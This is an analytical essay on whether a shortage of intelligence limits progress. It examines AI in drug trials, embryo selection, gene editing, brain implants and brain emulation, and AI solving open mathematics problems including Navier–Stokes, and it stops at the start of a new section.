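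Even if developers made perfect choices, they would need many patients. Sertkaya and colleagues' figures imply that a successful drug takes about 2,100 trial participants, and that each approval takes about 5,300 once failures are included. Ten times as many approvals as in 2025 would require about 2.4 million participants for each year's new drugs, or about 1 million if no drug failed. That is a small share of the people who are ill, but companies already struggle to enrol enough patients.

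### Kelly's "thinkism" and Amodei's reply

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. His main examples in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, are cancer and ageing. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Getting the data takes experiments, and these take time because cells live at their own pace. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

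Kelly expects simulation to be of limited help. A model of the body can run faster than a real body only if it leaves something out. Researchers then have to check that the missing details don't matter, which takes experiments in real time.

That is a good argument against instant cures, but it is compatible with much faster drug development. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead with models that leave out nearly everything about the Earth and the Moon. Drug developers likewise need only a model that predicts whether patients will get better, not a complete copy of a patient. Checking such a model might take years, but developers could then use it for many drugs. Kelly himself accepts that AI will make discovery significantly faster.

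In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts most of Kelly's premises but reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. He borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, which is how much one more unit of an input adds when the other inputs stay fixed. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

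He lists five things that can limit the answer:

- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals and machinery;
- missing data;
- complexity that no mind can untangle, as in chaotic systems;
- human constraints, such as laws and habits;
- the laws of physics.

Amodei expects these limits to severely restrict progress at first. Over time, he expects AI to find ways around many of them, for instance by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment. He predicts that AI smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, running as millions of copies, would achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

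He bases his estimate on the view that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of progress in biology. He infers that talent matters more than money or equipment, because the same few people often make several of these discoveries and many come from small, poorly funded projects. He also thinks many of them could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see how to use it.

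The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Biologists in the 1980s did not know what the system was for, and no experiment confirmed that it protects bacteria from viruses until 2007, so part of the delay was due to missing data. Repeated success may also reflect advantages other than talent. Still, Amodei's argument requires only that some of the delay came from a failure to make connections, which seems likely.

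His forecast is weaker on clinical trials. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so only a huge study can detect the benefit. Drugs with large effects get through trials faster. Covid vaccines won approval in nine months, and he thinks about a year from start to finish could become normal. The leukaemia drug imatinib supports part of his case, since it went from its first human trial in 1998 to American approval in 2001. But the Covid vaccines had unusual advantages. Governments paid for factories before the results were in, and the virus was so common that trials could measure protection within months. When a disease progresses over years, even an excellent drug needs time to show its effect.

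A decade has room for several one-year trials in sequence, each designed using the results of the last. But if human testing and approval still take seven years, AI could test many drugs at once, yet almost nothing learned from patients could be used in a second generation of drugs approved within the decade. Progress might still be much faster than today, but the decade probably wouldn't bring a century's worth.

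Some readers thought Amodei was too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader objected that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but that decreasing returns to intelligence will make the effect smaller than people imagine. That is plausible for drug trials, because an AI that already designs trials well can't make patients respond sooner by becoming smarter. Whether the same applies to AI research, where computing power may be the scarce input, is a separate question.

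### AI-designed drugs in trials

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. People disagree about what counts as AI-designed, because AI may find the target, design the molecule or only help refine it. The table lists five prominent cases.

| Drug and company | Disease | What AI did | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
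| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Helped refine the molecule | Phase 2 with 259 patients, then phase 3 | Skin much better in 67% of patients on the highest dose and 6% on placebo; phase 3 succeeded; FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Lung scarring | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase 2 with 71 patients; phase 3 with 320 under way | Better lung capacity on the highest dose in phase 2 |
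| Cancer vaccine (Moderna and Merck) | Melanoma | Chooses targets in each patient's tumour | Phase 3 | Succeeded in 2026 |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Found a new use for a known compound | Phase 2 with 62 patients | No lasting benefit; dropped in 2025 |
| VRG50635 (Verge) | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Found the target | Early-stage trial | Failed |

Rentosertib is the clearest test because AI did the most to develop it. In the phase 2 trial, the volume of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* reports that the phase 3 trial will treat each patient for 52 weeks, across 47 Chinese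 sites, and should finish at the end of 2029.

The drug's history also illustrates Amdahl's law. Insilico said it went from the target to a molecule ready for formal safety testing in about 18 months, which is very fast. Human trials started in 2021 and will have taken about eight years by the end of 2029, and a regulator will still have to review the results.

"Ageing clocks" could shorten some waits. These AI models use blood or tissue measurements to estimate how fast a body is ageing. Business Standard's *An AI-generated lung medicine may also 'cure' ageing, trial shows* describes a new analysis of 43 patients from the rentosertib trial, in which the drug lowered biological markers of age on six such clocks. If the clocks reliably predicted health and survival, researchers could test a drug against ageing in months instead of decades. Scientists still disagree about how informative the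 clocks are, and only long studies can settle that, as one would expect from Kelly's argument.

Success rates across many drugs should be more informative than individual cases, but the samples are small:

- A 2024 study that City News Service cites found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1 and about 40 percent passed phase 2. The second figure came from only ten drugs.
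- Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 percent of AI-enabled drugs at small companies passed phase 1, well above similar companies' other drugs, but that their phase 2 rate was no better.
- PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a phase 2 rate of 45 percent for companies built around AI, against 29 percent for the industry.

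The advantage in phase 1 is probably real, since it appears in different samples. But it may not all be due to AI. As Roland notes, most of the drugs in the IQVIA sample act on targets that scientists already knew, which may make them more likely to succeed. The evidence on phase 2 is contradictory. We would need phase 2 results from about 70 drugs to distinguish a true success rate of 45 percent from an industry rate of 29 percent.

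Phase 2 matters more, because most drugs fail there. Raising the phase 1 success rate from 60 to 75 percent would lift a drug's overall chance of approval from 12.5 to about 16 percent. If the phase 2 rate also rose to 45 percent, as in the PYMNTS figures, the chance would be just under 20 percent, and the same number of candidates would lead to about 1.6 times as many approvals.

*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". The review attributes this more to poor data about human biology than to poor algorithms. The chemist and Nobel laureate Michael Levitt said at a conference in Shanghai that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) also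 leaves open whether AI will develop better drugs. These judgements are fair for the drugs now in trials. But because trials take so long, those drugs come from AI systems that are several years old, so their results are weak evidence of what the AI of 2026 can do.

### Organisations, regulators and biology

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. Using drug development as an example, they argue that people who call trials the bottleneck are right but tend not to ask the useful question of how to make testing faster. They suggest studying what prevents computer simulation from replacing some tests, and rethinking how regulators work.

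They contrast this with the "technological determinism" they attribute to many AI chief executives, citing the prediction of a century's progress in a few years as an example. That is somewhat unfair to Amodei, who discusses trials and regulation at length. He and Kapoor and colleagues disagree mainly about how long such obstacles would last. So far the evidence favours Kapoor and colleagues, since enrolment took longer and the gaps between trials grew in 2025, when companies already had capable AI. Part of the reason is that investment in AI drug discovery goes mainly into designing molecules rather than into the slower work of testing them, according to a McKinsey finding reported by KSL.

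Their argument applies better to some delays than to others. A company could enrol patients faster if more hospitals took part and the paperwork were simpler. But the rentosertib trial treats each patient for 52 weeks because lung scarring progresses slowly, and reforming hospitals or regulators would not change that. A reliable early marker of the disease might shorten the trial, and greater intelligence could help scientists find one.

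Drug development is therefore strong evidence against the idea that greater intelligence is enough for very rapid progress, because a superintelligence that had to use today's trials would wait years to learn whether its first drugs worked. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that medicine needs greater intelligence. Faster enrolment and shorter gaps could save a few years per drug without greater intelligence, but such savings happen only once, and most drugs would still fail. They fail largely because disease is poorly understood, which is due partly to a shortage of thinking and partly to a shortage of data. If AI-designed drugs start to pass phase 2 much more often without a comparable improvement in the data, that will be good evidence that thinking was scarcer than data.

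## Embryo selection, brain implants and brain emulation: raising human intelligence

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed a field of research into making people better at solving complex problems. He regarded a thinker as a system of a person, their language, tools and methods, and the training to use them. Improving any part improves what the whole can do. Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick to show how a worse tool slows writing. If writing had always been that slow, he argued, people would have organised their thoughts differently, so a much better writing tool might change thinking too. The shorter *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963) counts both faster and better comprehension as gains. Engelbart's laboratory later invented the computer mouse.

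In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called this approach "intelligence amplification" and considered it a separate route to greater-than-human intelligence. He thought it would probably be much easier than building AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems. He had also hoped it would be safer, since people would take part in the change, but he ended up unsure because humans evolved to compete violently and a machine designed from scratch might be more benign. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the race to superintelligence, but they favour augmenting human researchers to solve AI's safety problems first.

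One of Vinge's suggestions was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament of this kind, ahead of grandmasters who also had computer help. Chess programs then improved until a human partner added very little. Tools can amplify intelligence only while people contribute something that the machine lacks, which is why many of Vinge's successors look to methods that would change the brain itself or copy it.

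### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection changes nobody's genes. It takes advantage of the differences between the embryos that a couple produces through in vitro fertilisation (IVF):

1. A woman takes hormones so that several eggs ripen at once, and doctors collect and fertilise them.
2. After five or six days, laboratory staff remove a few cells from each embryo and freeze the embryo.
3. A company reads the DNA in those cells and uses the parents' DNA to help fill in gaps.
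4. The company adds up thousands of small genetic effects to give each embryo a polygenic score. Researchers estimated these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people.
5. The parents choose an embryo, and a doctor transfers it to the womb.

Older genetic tests look for an extra chromosome or a single faulty gene. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) explains that doctors can reliably detect the conditions these cause. A polygenic score only indicates that a trait is more or less likely.

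Suppose a couple has ten embryos and the score explains 10 percent of the variation in IQ. The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo, compared with picking one at random, is:

15 × √0.10 × √0.5 × 1.54 ≈ 5 IQ points

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. The square root of 0.10 is the correlation between the score and IQ. The square root of 0.5 is there because siblings have half as much genetic variance among them as the whole population. The last number is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies, on average. For five embryos it is 1.16.

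| Variation the score explains | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (published scores a few years ago) | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
| 20% (best current score, on its developers' figures) | 5.5 points | 7.3 points |
| 33% (a possible ceiling for common variants) | 7.1 points | 9.4 points |

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, estimates that common genetic variants explain at least a third of the variation in scores on current intelligence tests. The last row uses this estimate. Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain, so doubling the gain from selecting among ten embryos would take about a thousand embryos.

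### What the companies claim

In 2025 the American company Herasight claimed that selection could add 6 to 9 IQ points, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that a rival, Nucleus Genomics, advertised 14 points in September 2026. That figure is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. An embryo chosen without the test would, on average, be an average one, and compared with that the gain is about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. The formula above gives the same results if the score explains 19 percent of the variation, as Nucleus says. In 2019 researchers had estimated gains of about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five.

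The best test of such a score compares siblings, who mostly share the same home circumstances. Among strangers, part of a score's apparent predictive power comes from home life, because parents pass on both genes and circumstances. In the most detailed published comparison, covering 4,642 pairs of British siblings, a difference of one standard deviation in a commercial score was associated with a difference of 0.355 standard deviations on a reasoning test. The reasoning test had only 13 questions and took a few minutes, so its results were noisy. After the developers corrected for the noise and added a smaller American sample, the figure rose to about 0.45, which corresponds to the 20 percent in the table.

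This correction explains most of the disagreement with sceptics. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, calculated that choosing among ten embryos with even a perfect score based on common variants could add only about 6 points. Gusev used uncorrected test results, and without the correction the commercial score would add 5.8 points, just under that limit. Correcting is reasonable in principle, because genes affect a person's ability, not their luck on a short test. But it assumes that the stable part of the test result is general intelligence, when it may partly be a narrower skill with words and numbers.

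There are other reasons to treat the higher figures with caution. The developers kept their method secret, so nobody else can rebuild the score, although the developers found a similar pattern with a weaker score made from public data. Using data on British twins, Lin, Procopio and colleagues found in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* that scores lost more of their predictive power within families. The commercial score also works less well outside the European populations that supplied most of the data. It kept about two thirds of its effect among African Americans and perhaps 60 percent among East Asian Americans.

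A realistic gain is therefore about 4 to 7 points with ten embryos, and 3 to 5 with the five or so that a typical IVF cycle produces. Some chosen embryos also fail to implant, and parents then have to use one with a lower score. *SRG 4*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, puts the rise in average test scores at about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, so selection at its best would match about two decades of that rise.

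An average gain is also a poor guide to any one child's IQ. If siblings' IQs have the typical correlation of about 0.45, a child from an embryo chosen for a 7-point gain would outscore a randomly chosen sibling only about 68 percent of the time. This helps explain why the American advertising industry's watchdog told Nucleus to stop implying that it could pick out the smartest embryo, even though the company's figure for the average gain may be roughly right. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening was unproven and that clinics should not use it yet.

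### Selecting again and again

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, describe a way round the small number of embryos. Laboratory staff would:

1. score a batch of embryos and keep the best;
2. take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm;
3. combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos;
4. repeat the process before transferring an embryo to a womb.

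Each round of selection replaces a human generation but might take only six months. Shulman and Bostrom assumed a score that captured all the effects of common variants, in which case choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points on average. Five rounds would add at most 65 points and ten rounds at most 130. With the 20 percent score from the table, five rounds would add at most about 36.

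Even that lower figure may be too high. Each round of selection uses up some of the genetic variation, and the score becomes less accurate as the embryos' DNA grows less like that of the people whose data it was derived from. Nobody knows whether small effects would keep adding up in a genome unlike any that has existed. Animal breeding suggests that they might. Breeders have made meat chickens grow several times faster than those of the 1950s, far outside the original range, but the birds often have weak legs and hearts.

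The missing step is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers did this for mouse eggs in 2016 and obtained healthy pups. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donor eggs, producing 82 eggs that could be fertilised. About 9 percent developed into early embryos after fertilisation, but those had the wrong chromosomes. The EA Forum's entry on *iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first human birth from stem cell-derived eggs or sperm. Without this technology, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* predicts significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

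### Editing genes

Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. In *Embryo Editing*, Branwen points out that editing doesn't need a large batch of embryos. If the first embryo fails to implant, the next can receive the same edits, whereas with selection, the next embryo has a lower score.

Raising intelligence through gene editing would take many edits, because thousands of common variants affect it, each very slightly. In 2014 Cornelius Rietveld and colleagues identified three variants that were each associated with about 0.3 IQ points per copy. Adding 10 points would take about 33 edits of that size, or 100 if the average effect were 0.1 points. Researchers would also have to know which letters of DNA to change. Neighbouring variants tend to pass from parent to child together, so a variant that predicts higher scores may only be near the one that causes them. If only one edit in three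 changed a variant that affects intelligence, making 100 useful edits would take 300 in total.

The risk of harm also grows with the number of edits. If each edit had a 1 percent chance of doing serious harm, an embryo with 100 edits would have a 37 percent chance of avoiding serious harm, and one with 300 edits would have a 5 percent chance. The standard method, CRISPR, cuts both strands of the DNA. In experiments on human embryos that Dieter Egli and colleagues reported in 2020, about half of the cuts went unrepaired, and the embryo then often lost all or part of a chromosome. Newer "base editors" change one letter without cutting both strands, but they can still alter the wrong place or miss some of an embryo's cells.

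Gene editing in humans has so far targeted single genes. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, trying to make them resistant to HIV. The edits differed from the natural variant he had meant to copy, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Treatments for people already born have been much more successful. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a base editor made for his rare liver disease. His condition improved, but the treatment altered only one gene in one organ. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells embryo selection, said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once may be "quite a few years away".

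### Brain implants

Implants can already help people who can't move or speak. The company Neuralink inserts 1,024 electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. Software learns which patterns of activity go with which intended movements and moves a cursor to match. About 20 people had the implant by early 2026. On a test of clicking targets, the fastest users reach 8 to 10 bits per second, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. That is close to what other people manage with a mouse.

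Other implants decode attempted speech. In 2023 a Stanford team enabled a woman with motor neurone disease to communicate at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. About one word in four was wrong. The following year, a team at the University of California, Davis, reached about 97 percent accuracy with another patient. These devices are very valuable to patients, but they restore a lost ability rather than add a new one.

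In 1993 Vinge thought that a brain link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. Implants in people still carry about 10 bits per second. Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, reported more than 200 bits per second in sheep in 2025, so engineers can probably build faster links.

It is much less clear that a faster link would make anyone cleverer. Neuralink co-founder Elon Musk argues that people need a direct connection to keep up with AI because typing and speaking are so slow. Bostrom argued against such links in his 2014 book, before Neuralink existed. He pointed out that the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, so the slow part is making sense of the data. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister have since estimated that people think and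 act at only about 10 bits per second, in tasks from typing to solving a Rubik's cube. They suggest that a telephone would do instead of an implant, since it already matches the speed of human language.

Amdahl's law, which limited the gain from faster thinking in drug development, applies here too. If a researcher spends a quarter of the day getting information into and out of computers, an instant link makes them at most a third more productive.

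The stronger case for implants is that they might change thinking itself. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region essential to memory, when epilepsy patients remembered something correctly. Playing similar patterns back through electrodes improved the patients' recall by about 35 percent. This is evidence that stimulation can improve a mental ability, but there were few patients, many had poor memories to begin with, and the tasks were simple. No implant has raised the general intelligence of a healthy person.

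Vinge also suggested putting electrodes into animal embryos, so that the brain could grow around them and learn to use them. In 2025 Jia Liu's group at Harvard grew a soft mesh of electrodes into tadpoles' brains. The mesh recorded brain activity as they developed but gave them no new abilities.

Brain implants require surgery, so a healthy person would need to gain a lot from one to justify the risk. In Neuralink's first patient, most of the electrode threads slipped out of place within weeks, although better software restored the lost speed of cursor control. A phone already gives quick access to nearly all published knowledge without surgery.

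### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation means running a particular brain as a computer program. An early emulation would be no cleverer than the person it copied, but it would be useful for its speed and because people could run a thousand copies of an excellent scientist, each fully trained from the start.

Brain emulation has three stages. First, researchers preserve a brain, slice it into sections thousands of times thinner than a millimetre, and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Next, software traces every nerve cell, or neuron, through the images and marks the synapses, where neurons connect, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring map, or connectome. Finally, programmers write rules for how each neuron and synapse behaves and run the whole network.

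Brain emulation has advanced furthest in fruit flies. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In 2025 other teams released maps that also cover the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a simulation in which every neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires if the total passes a threshold. Stimulating the simulated taste neurons activated the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, and about nine in ten of the model's predictions matched experiments.

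In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems linked this model to a simulated body that walked, groomed itself and fed. The brain model chose among actions and steered, but separate software worked out how to move the legs. The simulated fly could not learn, and the model left out hormones and most of the other chemicals that change how a fly's neurons respond. Some enthusiasts overstated the result by calling it the first uploaded animal.

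Work on mice is at an earlier stage. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times as large. Before mapping the tissue, researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. They also trained an AI model on the recordings, without using the wiring, to predict the neurons' responses to new videos. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated a mouse's entire cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. The team filled in most of the wiring from statistics, so the simulation was not a copy of any individual mouse's cortex.

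Three things are still missing:

- **Scale.** Correcting the fly map took about 33 person-years. At the same rate per neuron, a mouse would take some 17,000 person-years and a human, with 86 billion neurons, about 20 million. Better AI should reduce this enormously, but mammals' neurons are also larger and harder to trace.
- **Function.** A picture of a synapse gives only a rough idea of its strength and doesn't show how it changes with learning. Biologists have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, yet no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. In 2023 Andrew Leifer's group stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and found that the map alone predicted the responses poorly, partly because some signals travel outside the synapses.
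- **Tests.** Researchers can check whether a simulated fly feeds at the right moment. They have no agreed way to tell whether a simulated scientist would still have good ideas.

Computing power may be less of an obstacle. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second if simple models of neurons are enough. The largest supercomputers now reach that speed, but more detailed models would need 10,000 times as many operations per second. Storing images of the brain would be harder. The images of a cubic millimetre of human cortex that Harvard and Google mapped took up 1.4 million gigabytes, and a human brain is over a million times larger.

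### Objections to enhancement

In Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, two bioethicists compare Nucleus with Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for fraud, because they think the product can't do what it promises. That is a good objection to the advertising, but it weakens if the scores improve. In Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), the bioethicist James Tabery worries that parents who have paid for a clever child may blame the child for poor marks, and better scores would not remove that worry. The companies reply that they have validated their scores carefully and that critics also condemned IVF at first.

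Others fear a new eugenics. The usual defence is that the old eugenicists used state coercion, while parents now choose freely. In *A not so new eugenics*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow attacks the stronger claim that parents have a duty to produce the best children they can. Sparrow argues that if there is one best kind of child, this duty leads back towards the world that eugenicists wanted a century ago. The argument works against a duty to enhance but is weaker against permitting enhancement, although competition for school places and jobs could put parents under much the same pressure.

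Inequality is a serious concern at today's prices, since embryo screening costs up to $50,000 on top of the cost of IVF. One of Vinge's readers warned him in the early 1990s that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite". Public funding could widen access, as it has for IVF in some countries, and everyone could use the discoveries of a few enhanced scientists. But people without enhancement would still have to compete with those who had it.

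Repeated selection would create and destroy several generations of embryos, and the resulting child's immediate genetic parents would be embryos that were never born. Anyone who gives early embryos moral status will find this unacceptable. The New Atlantis criticises the scheme and accuses supporters of enhancement of discussing its ethics without ever considering whether to reject it. People who don't share that view of embryos still have reason to worry about safety, since the first children would bear the risk of an experiment they could not consent to. The same applies to editing embryos' genes, which would also affect the children's descendants.

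Emulations might be able to suffer. A flawed early copy of a human could be in distress, and its owners could run it thousands of times. Testing on simpler animals first would reduce that risk but not remove it.

The United States allows screening embryos for intelligence, while Britain, Germany and France restrict or ban it, according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*. Some British patients have got around their country's rules by obtaining their embryos' genetic data from their clinic and sending it to an American company for scoring.

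### Which routes could matter before AI does

| Route | Likely gain | Effect on research | Cost | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of embryo selection | 3 to 7 IQ points | About 25 years after the choice | $10,000 to $50,000, plus IVF | IVF patients, mainly of European ancestry |
| Repeated selection | Up to about 36 points in five rounds, if scores stay accurate | 2060s at the earliest | Unknown | Very few families at first |
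| Embryo editing | 0.1 to 0.3 points per correct edit | 2060s or later | Unknown | Very few families at first |
| Brain implants | None shown in healthy people | Soon after a proven gain, since adults could use them | Brain surgery and a custom device | Volunteers in trials |
| Brain emulation | No gain per mind, but unlimited copies | Immediate once it works, probably decades away | Billions of dollars for a mouse map alone at recent prices | Anyone with enough computers |

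The number of people an enhancement reaches can matter more than how much each person gains. Bostrom once calculated that a drug that made ten million scientists 1 percent better at thinking would be equivalent to adding 100,000 scientists. Embryo selection has so far reached few people. According to Michigan Public, companies had scored embryos for hundreds of prospective parents by May 2026, resulting in dozens or perhaps hundreds of babies.

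Even much wider use of embryo selection would do little at first. About 2.6 percent of American babies are conceived through IVF. If selection raised the IQ of every one of them by 5 points, the number of people with IQs above 145 would eventually rise by about 5 percent. Research effort has had to double so quickly to sustain growth that a 5 percent increase in the number of researchers would be enough for less than a year.

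The delay is a bigger problem. A child from an embryo chosen in 2026 will start research in about 2051. Repeated selection might have a far larger effect. In *New Paper* (2013), MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, thought that only repeated selection and brain emulation could raise human ability enough to change the odds of solving AI safety in time. But repeated selection requires making usable human eggs or sperm from stem cells, which no one has yet done, and the first children would still have to grow up. AI already does part of research, so the children would have to catch up with machines that had improved for another thirty years or more.

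Implants and emulation avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but both depend on AI. Implants need it to decode brain signals, and emulation needs it to trace neurons. Progress in AI therefore brings these routes closer without putting them ahead of AI. Any of these routes would matter before AI does only if AI development halted for a long time. The only exception is Engelbart's original route, better tools for thinking, which already works and now consists largely of AI.

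If AI stalled, the delay would matter much less, because a shrinking population takes generations to stop progress. If every couple eventually used IVF and chose from ten embryos, raising their children's IQs by 7 points, the share of people with IQs above 145 would roughly quadruple. That would offset the loss of such people from about 140 years of population decline at 1 percent a year.

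## Mathematics in 2026: AI and the problems people had left open

Mathematicians need little beyond time to think and one another's papers, while researchers in other fields may have to wait for crops to ripen or patients to respond. So if a shortage of thinking holds back progress in any field, it should do so in mathematics. In 2026 AI companies tested this on a large scale by running their models on unsolved problems.

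*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post by the user djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most solved in a single year was four. People had solved fewer than one a year on average over that period, and the rate rose at least 70-fold. By comparison, in the simple model of drug development, even infinitely fast thinking speeds up development only about 1.4 times.

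Mentions measure how famous a problem is, which is only loosely related to how hard it is. A problem solved in 1995 also had less time to be mentioned than one still open in 2025, so the count may understate the human rate unless the ranking corrects for this. But the correction would have to be very large to explain a 70-fold difference.

djbinder found no evidence that AI succeeds mostly by searching for counterexamples. A single counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture, and searching for one can take more patience than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

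The largest batch of solutions came on 6 October. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and it solved 372. The average solution took as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). Most solutions needed only a single prompt (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI did not say which problems the model failed to solve, roughly nine in ten, so outsiders can't tell what kinds it still finds hard.

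### The last step on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the speed at some point in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that it can. The problem was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000.

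People had already done much of the work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined infinitely many layers of flow, none of which breaks down on its own, into a single flow that does. An outside force drives each layer. Each force is smooth, but their sum need not be, and the prize problem requires a smooth sum. By 2023 they had shown that the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction, break down under a rough force. The remaining step was to build a similar layered flow with a smooth total force.

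OpenAI's researchers started the search on 1 September and guided it throughout:

1. They set separate groups of AI agents to prove and to disprove that flows always stay smooth.
2. They also tried easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents showed that the Euler equations can break down with no outside force at all.
3. They moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result.
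4. They collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others.

A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof after 88 hours. In their solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin. Several terms in the equations grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. Writing the proof in Lean so that a computer could check it took another 17 hours.

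If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or about 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words. A person talking at 160 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 5,000 years to say that many. Much of the text must have come from pursuing dead ends, but few human research programmes could pursue so many.

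The AI's contribution is hard to isolate. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on related problems using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, as Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations with a force. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, but that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products may have improved its models.

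People would probably have eventually found the last step themselves. The problem was old, but the successful strategy dated from Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation, and most of the field was pursuing a different, computer-based approach. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody believed the equations could break down.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

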